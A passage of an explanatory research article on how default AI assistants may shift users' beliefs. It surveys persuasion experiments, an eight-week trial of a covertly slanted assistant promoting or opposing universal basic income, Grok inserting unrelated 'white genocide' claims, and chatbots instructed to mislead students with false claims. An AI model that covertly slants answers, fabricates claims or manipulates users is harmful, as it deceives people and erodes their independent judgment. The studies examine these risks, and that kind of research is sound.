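where $\phi$ is the fraction of the channel's viewers who leave, $d$ is how far the channel moved, and $g$ is the distance between its new position and the place they go. In the example, one viewer in eight leaves, the channel moved 4 points, and the left-wing channel is now 9 points away. That offsets 28% of the shift, and the right-wing viewers who arrive from the private channels add another 6%. Without those arrivals, 44% of the main channel's viewers would have to leave to cancel the shift completely.

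If a default assistant becomes slanted and those who leave go to one that answers as the default used to, then $g$ equals $d$ and the offset is the fraction who leave. In the model of search engine use, 34% of people never reconsidered their default, so even if everyone else left, switching would offset only about two-thirds of the slant. If slanted answers drove away as few people as Bing's reversed results did, switching would offset almost none of the slant.

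Switching can also keep the average view roughly in place while moving people's views further apart. The 35 people who stay with the main public channel still shift by the full amount, however many others switch, and the five who leave for the left-wing channel end up further from the centre than they started.

Italian viewers could tell from a change of government that control of public television was about to change. Assistant users may get no such signal when an update changes the answers. They could still lose trust in the assistant and keep using it, as some left-wing viewers may have done with public television, but only if they noticed the change.

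### Free access to an uncensored internet

People also have to want to look elsewhere before they will switch. Economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities and gave a randomly chosen majority 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses the censorship.

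Access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never activated it, and almost none of those who activated it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang had largely removed cost and technical difficulty, so these can't have been the main obstacles.

Another group got the tool and about four months of encouragement, including quizzes that paid for correct answers. Students could find the answers on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. They began to read foreign news, kept reading it after the payments stopped, and became more willing to pay for access themselves. By the end, they knew more about events that the Chinese media had censored, trusted the government less, and were more pessimistic about the economy. These changes lasted as long as the study did.

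So the students' lack of interest could change with experience. They seem to have underestimated how useful the foreign sites were until they had spent time on them, as Google users underestimated Bing. Censorship had kept them from learning what they were missing, so they had little reason to get round it. Students also told their roommates some of what they learned, but not enough for a few curious readers to inform everyone else.

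The experiment shows the effect of reading foreign news regularly after being led to it, not just of having the choice to read it. Its sources also differed much more than those most assistant users face. Blocked newspapers reported events that Chinese ones could not mention, while ChatGPT and Gemini draw on much of the same material. The participants were students at good universities, who might learn more from a new source than other people would, or might already have known more.

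Nadia, whose phone came with assistant A, could install B in a minute but never does. The Beijing experiment gives two reasons to doubt that A must suit her, or that its influence on her must be small because she is free to leave. She might value B once she had used it, even though she has never looked for an alternative. Using B regularly might also change her beliefs, so part of what she believes now may depend on her never having tried it.

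This applies less to the many people who already use both assistants. For the others, the freedom to switch limits a default's influence only to the extent that they switch. A trial that only reminded people like Nadia that other assistants exist would probably find no change in their beliefs, even if the assistants gave very different answers. To find out whether the answers matter, researchers would have to get people to use another assistant for weeks, as Chen and Yang got students to read foreign news.

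## How far can one conversation with a chatbot move a belief?

Chen and Yang spent months getting students to read foreign news, whereas chatbot researchers usually pay people for one short conversation and ask for their opinions before and after it. In most of these experiments, the researchers tell the chatbot to argue for one side, and it moves opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. A default assistant normally has no such instruction, so its influence would come from any slant in its ordinary answers. Far fewer studies have tested this kind of influence, and one of the clearest found an effect about a quarter as large.

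### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The average increase across all conditions was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed.

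These figures are points on an agreement scale, not percentages of people. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50. So the figures can't go straight into the formula for the persuasion rate, which counts people who changed their behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied many features of the AI to see which made it more persuasive:

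| What changed | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o after further training by its developer (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of tailoring is some comfort to anyone who worries that an assistant could exploit their personal information. But the models in the experiment had only a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and a few demographic details, much less than an assistant can gather in a year. The first row of the table is more worrying for default assistants, because an update could make one noticeably more persuasive even if its political lean stayed the same.

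A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change a more firmly held view, people's choice of candidate in a national election. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates in conversations with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved voters on the other side by about 10 points. Much of the difference is probably because Americans had had years to make up their minds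 about Trump. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the shift lasted until a later follow-up.

Lin and colleagues say their effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, but they take the figures for adverts from other studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots and adverts within one experiment. Participants either talked to a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds about the same policy. Across three policies, the two were almost equally persuasive. So chatbots may seem more persuasive than adverts partly because people in surveys sit through whatever they are shown, whereas people look away from adverts in real campaigns.

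The comparison with human persuaders is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which participants talked to an AI or to a champion debater or professional canvasser. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AIs moved opinions about 5 points more than these experts did and also got people to give more money to charity. Everyone was typing, which favours the AI because it can produce a dozen relevant facts while a person is still writing the first one. An earlier pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AIs and people about equally persuasive, so Tadepalli thinks newer models have become more persuasive than people.

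### What makes people change their minds?

In the British experiments, the number of factual claims an AI made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations might have been responsible. Appeals to people's values, which many political psychologists recommend, worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

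A more direct test is to take the facts away. When Lin and colleagues told their AI not to use any, it lost more than half its persuasive effect. Research on conspiracy theories gives a similar result in more detail. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that a conversation with an AI could make believers much less sure of a conspiracy theory, though it wasn't clear why. It might have been the evidence, the AI's apparent neutrality or just its patience. For their follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one part of the conversation at a time:

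| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original kind of conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

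Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The others could also have weakened it by a few points, but each altered version had fewer than 140 participants, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

The short replies also suggest that more facts aren't always better. They contained eight or nine fewer claims per conversation than the usual ones. If each claim had added 0.3 points to the effect, as in the British experiments, leaving them out should have reduced it by about 2.5 points, but the short replies worked at least as well. Perhaps the AI only needs to answer the person's own reasons for believing something, and a few well-chosen facts are enough for that.

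In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message written in reply to the participant's own account of the belief. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. In the British experiments, a static message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This matters for defaults because many people ask an assistant one question, read the answer and leave, and that answer could still have most of the effect of a conversation.

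### How big is the effect on conspiracy beliefs?

In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, which they plan to keep up to date. Across nine trials in the review, AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The two experiments from 2024 had reported reductions of 0.79 and 1.15 SD.

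The newer figure doesn't necessarily mean the effect has shrunk. Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above, so the initial ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. After the conversation, when some people had changed their minds and others hadn't, the standard deviation was 24.6. The same fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 SD if we divide by the first number and 0.44 SD if we divide by the second. Comparing chatbots with newspapers or television in SDs requires knowing which standard deviation each study used.

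The second experiment in the follow-up gives the cleanest estimate because its control group talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 13 points more in the debunking conversations than in the control group. Among those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. That is a large effect for one conversation, though most people still believed the theory afterwards.

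### Persuasive answers are often less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check the chatbots' claims, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reliable. About 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

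The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of good supporting facts when pushed to produce as many as possible.

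The errors can also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". An assistant could have the same problem without anyone intending it.

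### Chatbots that just answer

The conspiracy experiments show that an AI can change someone's mind without being told to persuade, since the version told only to inform was as persuasive as the original. That version still had the person's stated belief and gave evidence against it, as most assistants would if asked whether the moon landing was fake. But the choice of default matters only where assistants A and B would answer differently, and both would say the landing was real.

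Shu and colleagues (2026), in an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, came closer to testing a difference of that kind. They had 1,912 people read about two historical events in either GPT-4o summaries or Wikipedia entries. Nobody had told GPT-4o to take a side. On a five-point scale, opinions averaged 3.57 among those who read the GPT-4o summaries and 3.47 among those who read Wikipedia. The 0.10 difference equals 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average effect in the British experiments.

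This comparison resembles the one between Nadia and Tom, because both groups read about the same subject and only the source differed. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was the slanted source, since Wikipedia's editors also have to choose what to include and stress. It also doesn't show how two assistants would compare. People tend to have weaker opinions about history than about current politics, so the difference might be smaller for a subject like immigration.

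An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), did use current politics. In it, 935 American voters had a five-exchange conversation about Joe Biden and Donald Trump with an AI that had no instruction to favour either. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, a change that 18 people switching from Trump to Biden would have been enough to produce. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and participants first had to explain their choice to the AI, which could have made some of them reconsider regardless of what the AI said next.

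A biased AI writing tool can change people's attitudes even when they don't ask it for information. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own attitudes moved towards that side. Most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. The extra information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the change, so the writers may partly have persuaded themselves by putting the argument in their own words. Assistants are now built into email and word processors, so people could encounter this kind of influence in everyday writing. The tool in the experiment was deliberately one-sided, though, and an ordinary one would probably have a weaker effect.

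### Do warnings help?

People are harder to persuade when they think the AI is biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Of those who saw the warning, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who did not.

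The warned participants stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than the others. A milder message without the photo worked almost as well, reducing persuasion by 23%. Both messages had a larger effect than one that mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured, so thinking that the AI sided with the other party seems to have mattered more than doubting its reliability in general.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a larger reduction from a warning that didn't mention parties. It told people that someone can instruct an AI to persuade them and that the AI may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in political opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect.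 Trust in AI in general didn't measurably fall, so the warning seems to have made people warier of that conversation but not of AI in general.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by nearly half, but that was only about 2 points out of 100 when averaged across the experiments.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds made no clear difference. The results don't necessarily conflict. The warned group's belief fell slightly less than the original group's, and the data are compatible with the warning reducing the AI's persuasive effect by anything from zero to more than half. Warnings may also have less effect when the AI has strong evidence on its side, as it usually does against a conspiracy theory. Political opinions have decent arguments on both sides, so someone told to expect a one-sided case can more easily think of what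 is missing.

Warnings didn't protect people using biased autocomplete, whether given before or after the writing task. One possible reason is that a warning helps people argue back, and autocomplete users have nobody to argue with because the words appear in their own sentences.

A phone maker could try to protect its users by putting a warning in the assistant. But participants in these experiments read the warning moments before a conversation, and someone who saw it every day for a year would probably stop noticing it. Warnings can also help people keep false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI was meant to correct misconceptions, and suspicion of bias helped people hold on to them.

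### What a paid conversation can't show

All these experiments ensure that participants have the conversation or do the reading, so they measure only the effect on people who are exposed to an argument. The average effect of a default assistant also depends on how many of its users are exposed. Suppose one in twenty people given assistant A ever discusses nuclear power with it. If A argued for nuclear power as hard as the chatbots in the British experiments did, and moved those people by 10 points, the whole group's average opinion would move by half a point. If A's ordinary answers only leaned slightly towards nuclear power, and moved those people by 2.5 points, the average would move by about 0.1 points. A researcher would need a very large sample to detect either change.

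Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. Their participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But they had signed up for a study and set aside time for it. Someone who opens an assistant to plan dinner may not want to talk about energy policy for nine minutes.

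Velez and colleagues point out that the people who do raise politics with an assistant are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Survey experiments avoid this selection problem by assigning the topic, so their average effect includes many people who would never have raised it.

Other features of the experiments could make them understate the effect of a default. Participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas Nadia may come to trust A and ask it about the same subject many times.

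So far, there is little sign of large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI persuasion was working in the real world and found none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes slightly more cautiously that AIs "probably" don't yet out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Neither conclusion rules out a slow effect of defaults. A persuasion campaign has a target and a deadline, but an assistant with a slight lean has neither, so its influence would be hard to spot without comparing people who had been given different assistants. In their eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot that argued against its users' views when the topic came up with one that didn't. The effect was about a tenth of that of a single paid conversation.

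## What happened when people used a slanted assistant for eight weeks?

Experiments that pay people to discuss a subject with a chatbot show that it can change their minds. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use an assistant for whatever they like and it argues for something only when the chance arises. They gave thousands of American voters the same assistant, secretly slanted it on one policy for some of them, and measured everyone's opinions eight weeks later. This is the nearest anyone has come to testing a slanted default. But the researchers randomised only the slant, so the experiment can't show whether a default changes which assistant people use.

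### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and most of the other features of ChatGPT or Gemini. In summer 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For about four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

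In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 1,422 | Argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject fitted | Something unrelated |
| Ordinary | 1,106 | Unmodified | Something unrelated |
| One conversation | 632 | Unmodified | A chatbot argued openly against their view of universal basic income |

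Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI. An AI company might also want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The slanted assistant could bring up UBI briefly, at most once in a conversation, and otherwise behaved normally. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

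The app also had a default AI model, and participants could change to a more capable one with a switch at the top of the screen. Only 28% of them used the more capable model even once during the eight weeks.

### One point against twenty-one

Using the slanted assistant for eight weeks moved opinions of UBI by 0.034 SD towards the side it argued for (95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. A shift of 0.034 SD would move someone with the median opinion past one or two people in every hundred, and a shift of 0.36 SD would move them past about 14.

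One survey question asked about a universal basic income of $1,500 a month. Velez and colleagues treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum, counting neutral answers as votes against. The slanted assistant moved the vote about 1 percentage point in the direction of its slant (−1.6 to 3.7), which could be chance. The single conversation moved it 21 points (17 to 25).

The researchers call the 0.034 SD effect statistically significant, using a test they had planned in advance that looks only for movement in the expected direction. With a more conventional test, the result would be borderline, since the interval touches zero. They also asked one of the UBI questions in weekly surveys and detected no effect in any of them.

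Based on the upper end of the interval, this slant almost certainly moved opinions less than a fifth as much as one open conversation did. But the results don't rule out a 3-point shift in the imaginary referendum, which could decide a close vote.

### Why was the effect so small?

UBI rarely came up. People in the slanted group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in roughly 3.4% of them, or about two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60%, and the rest never saw UBI mentioned.

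Some mentions also hedged instead of arguing. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the slanted group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. That is the first stage. If these people had moved as much as those who had the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been

$$0.51 \times 0.36 \approx 0.18 \text{ SD}$$

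The actual average effect was 0.034 SD. Dividing it by 0.51 gives the effect on people who met the argument because of their assignment, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. So the rarity of meeting the argument explains a factor of about two in the gap between the slanted assistant and the open conversation, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

The most likely reason is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in the slanted assistant's conversations and 212 in the open ones. People who had asked for help with a budget were also focused on the budget rather than on UBI. Neither the issue nor the AI models can explain the gap, because in a separate test with 1,000 paid participants, one conversation with the same models moved opinions of UBI by 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on the model.

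Timing probably contributed too. Some people had seen the argument weeks before the final survey, whereas the open conversation took place during it. In the 24 hours before they answered, about a quarter of respondents had written something that gave the assistant an opening to make the argument. Among them, the estimated effect on those who saw the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the estimate for the whole group. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and these people may differ from the rest, but the result fits an effect that fades quickly.

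The open conversation's effect would have faded too. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the slanted assistant's effect was so small. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the 0.36 SD would have shrunk to about 0.14, or four times the slanted assistant's effect instead of ten. An assistant that people were still using could also keep renewing its influence. The tenfold gap compares the two methods' effects at the end of the experiment, so it may overstate the difference in lasting influence.

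### Does more exposure have more effect?

Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the slant began to predict how often each person would give the assistant a chance to persuade them. The third of people predicted to give it the most chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third predicted to give it the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded than the second.

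This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People in the slanted group had an average of about 1.2 persuasive conversations each. If each conversation had the same effect, it moved opinion by about 0.03 SD. One extra conversation would have added another 0.03 SD, which is too little for a study of this size to detect. We can't tell from the experiment whether the effects of ten or a hundred such conversations would add up.

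The assistant could work in a case for UBI more easily than a case against it. The subject came up 3.0 times on average for people assigned the favourable argument, compared with 1.8 times for those assigned the opposing one. Opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it, while supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. The difference could be chance, but in the open conversation, supporters moved more than opponents. An assistant that can only make passing remarks may be better at spreading ideas that sound like helpful suggestions than at spreading objections.

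### When the slant was in the answer

A smaller trial during the four weeks of practice may be closer to how a default assistant would influence people. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It told a random half that social media is good for mental health and didn't bring up the harms on its own, while giving the rest a balanced account.

In that week's survey, people who had the one-sided version were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. That is five times the slanted assistant's effect on opinions of UBI and about half the effect of the open conversation. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks. Beliefs about the experts recovered more slowly. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first survey.

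The researchers hadn't registered this trial in advance, and about a third of participants didn't answer the first survey. But it tested slanted answers to questions people asked about the subject itself, which the UBI experiment largely didn't. A default assistant with a political lean can leave out half the answer when someone asks about UBI, without having to steer a conversation about budgets towards it. On a subject that people ask about, the effect of a hidden slant could be nearer to 0.17 SD than to 0.03 SD.

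### How often do people ask about politics?

Velez and colleagues argue that such questions are rare, citing data from the company that makes Claude. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. It did this by having Claude read each conversation and answer a fixed set of questions about it. Five weeks later came the election, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which appeared after the experiment's results, gives much higher figures for Election Day:

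| Share of American conversations with Claude | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Touched on politics (in September, also public policy or social issues) | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Were about elections or voting | 0.51% | Over 5% |
| Asked whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Not given |

EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports 0.01% as the upper end of the confidence interval, so the true share in September may have been lower.

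The measured share of political conversations depends as much on the definition of politics as on the date. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, found that politics made up only about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. It counted conversations whose main subject was politics or public records, while the 5.75% figure includes conversations such as a student's essay on housing policy or a question about government services. In the outside analysis, about half of the political conversations ended in an explanation and only 3% in advice. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

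Political topics were similarly rare in the UBI experiment. About 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms, 0.7% the war in Iran, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%.

Even if only a small share of conversations are political, one person can still have them regularly. At the September rates, someone who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would have about 30 that touch on politics and two or three about elections. These are averages, so some people would have many more and others none.

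In the Election Day figures, most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they are likely to know least. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) had already reported voters doing this in October. One reader of the outside analysis commented that people tend to ask about things they aren't sure of, so an answer they sought out might change their preferences more than one a researcher put in front of them. That seems plausible, but the UBI experiment didn't test it.

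All of Anthropic's figures describe Claude, which few people use. In an April 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, about 4% of American adults said they had used it in the past week. People who use the assistant that came with their phone might ask about politics more or less often than Claude users do, and there is no comparable breakdown for them.

### What a slant costs the company

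In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so out of place that newspapers soon reported on them. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a trade-off. A company that wants to influence more people has to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and either makes the attempt easier to spot.

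Even the restrained assistant aroused some suspicion. People in the slanted group agreed more than those in the ordinary group that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). The slant reduced people's willingness to keep using the assistant about three times as much as it changed their opinion of UBI, which looks like a bad deal for a company.

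The evidence on behavior was less clear. Trust in the assistant didn't measurably fall, and the slanted group sent only four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, a difference that could easily be chance. The payments for weekly use may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving. On the other hand, the consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. The differences in ratings were only just statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked.

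A default assistant could lose fewer users over slanted answers, if its users are as slow to leave as the people in the search engine experiment were. A year after Grok's bad week, a fifth of the assistant users in Zou's survey had used it in the past month, although this doesn't show how many users it had lost.

Velez and colleagues expect outside auditors to catch a hidden slant that users miss. The slant has to appear in what the assistant writes, so auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could notice when the answers change. This works best if everyone gets the same answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, points out that audits typically ignore how a chatbot adapts to what it remembers about each user. In its audit, 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, first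 with memory on and then with it off.

In the UBI experiment, the assistant argued against each person's existing view, so it supported UBI with some people and opposed it with others. An ordinary audit could miss this, because averaging the assistant's answers across many users could show little overall lean.

### Would a real company have more influence or less?

The experiment doesn't seem to have any published responses yet, as it came out only on November 25, 2026. Two commentators had reached similar conclusions shortly before. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argued that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Tadepalli gives the example of a midterm campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. A default assistant gets attention more easily than that campaign did because its users come to it, though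 usually for something other than politics.

Several features of the experiment probably made the slanted assistant more influential than it would have been in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to use it, picked an issue on which opinions are easy to change, and modified the app to create more opportunities for the issue to come up. Abortion or immigration would have come up less often, and users' opinions on them would have been harder to change. The sample was also unusual, with about three registered Democrats for every Republican.

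Other features of the experiment also limited the assistant's effect. The slant came from a short instruction telling the assistant to be discreet. A company could instead train the model to be persuasive, which added several points to its effect in the British experiments, or have it draw on one-sided sources. It could also slant answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues reply, correctly, that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to find it, but it would also have more chances to influence users. Their assistant raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations and often had to change the subject to do so. By Anthropic's broad definition, 5.75% of conversations already touch on politics or social issues, so an assistant with a general lean could reach more conversations without introducing a new subject.

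The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing over time, but most of the slanted group hadn't yet seen the argument during the first five weeks, so there was little to accumulate. Participants had also known the assistant for only a month when the slant began. Those who already trusted it shifted by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who didn't, though the difference may well be due to chance. If it isn't, an assistant that someone has relied on for years could have more influence than this one did.

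## Do people trust and question an assistant differently once they are used to it?

Someone may use the assistant on their phone for years, much longer than the UBI experiment lasted. Over that time they might trust it more, stop checking its answers, or form habits about what they ask. The evidence that trust grows with use is weaker than surveys suggest. People seem to trust chatbots from the start, and in experiments they became warier of a bad one only when they were shown the right answers. Habits also seem to form early, so the first few weeks with a default could matter more than later years.

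### Users trust chatbots more than non-users do

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, found that 44% of chatbot users said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. About 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news.

Like the gap between Claude's users and non-users, this one could appear even if nobody's trust ever changed. Suppose 20% of people trust chatbot news, the survey's overall figure. If 22% of people who trust it use chatbots for news, and only 7% of everyone else does, then 10% of the population are users. In that case, 44% of users and 17% of non-users trust chatbot news, as in the survey. The Reuters Institute found that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news.

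Zou's survey shows that assistants start from different levels of trust. Among people who knew of an assistant but didn't use it, 54% ranked ChatGPT among their three most trusted, compared with 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Among users, the shares were similar for ChatGPT (78%) and Claude (76%), so the gap between users and non-users was 24 points for ChatGPT and 35 for Claude. Because Claude's gap is larger due to lower trust among non-users, it is only weak evidence that using Claude raises trust more than using ChatGPT does.

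Among 592 people who ranked both assistants, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, but Zou acknowledges that her survey can't show whether use or trust came first.

Trust among non-users may matter more for defaults. Over half of the people who don't use ChatGPT or Gemini already trust them, so many people may trust a default assistant from a famous company before they first use it.

Trust can also come from attitudes that have little to do with the assistant. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those who trusted institutions more also tended to feel more emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, relative to ChatGPT. This is only a correlation, but a lack of experience with either kind of product can't explain it.

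### Do people notice when an assistant is always wrong?

Experiments can control an assistant's track record, which surveys can't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether people learn to ignore bad advice. In three of their four experiments, American students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

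In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how many students then adopted its answer:

| Experiment | Did students learn the right answer after each conversation? | AI had always been right | AI had been right half the time | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
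| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When students learned the right answers, they relied less on an AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, the AI's past accuracy had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. In the third experiment, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded more students than the one that had always been right, but that comparison included fewer than 100 people and the 10-point gap could easily be chance.

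The third experiment was also a harder test for the AI. On the last question, it had to talk students out of the correct answer they had been most confident about, whereas the first two experiments ended with a question the student had felt unsure about. Almost half the students without feedback still gave up their right answer on the AI's advice, after it had been wrong four times in a row.

In the second experiment, students were somewhat more suspicious of the AI that had always been wrong, but they followed it as often as the one that had always been right. When they rated how often the AI said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, the first scored 4.0 and the second 3.0. Even with feedback, they couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

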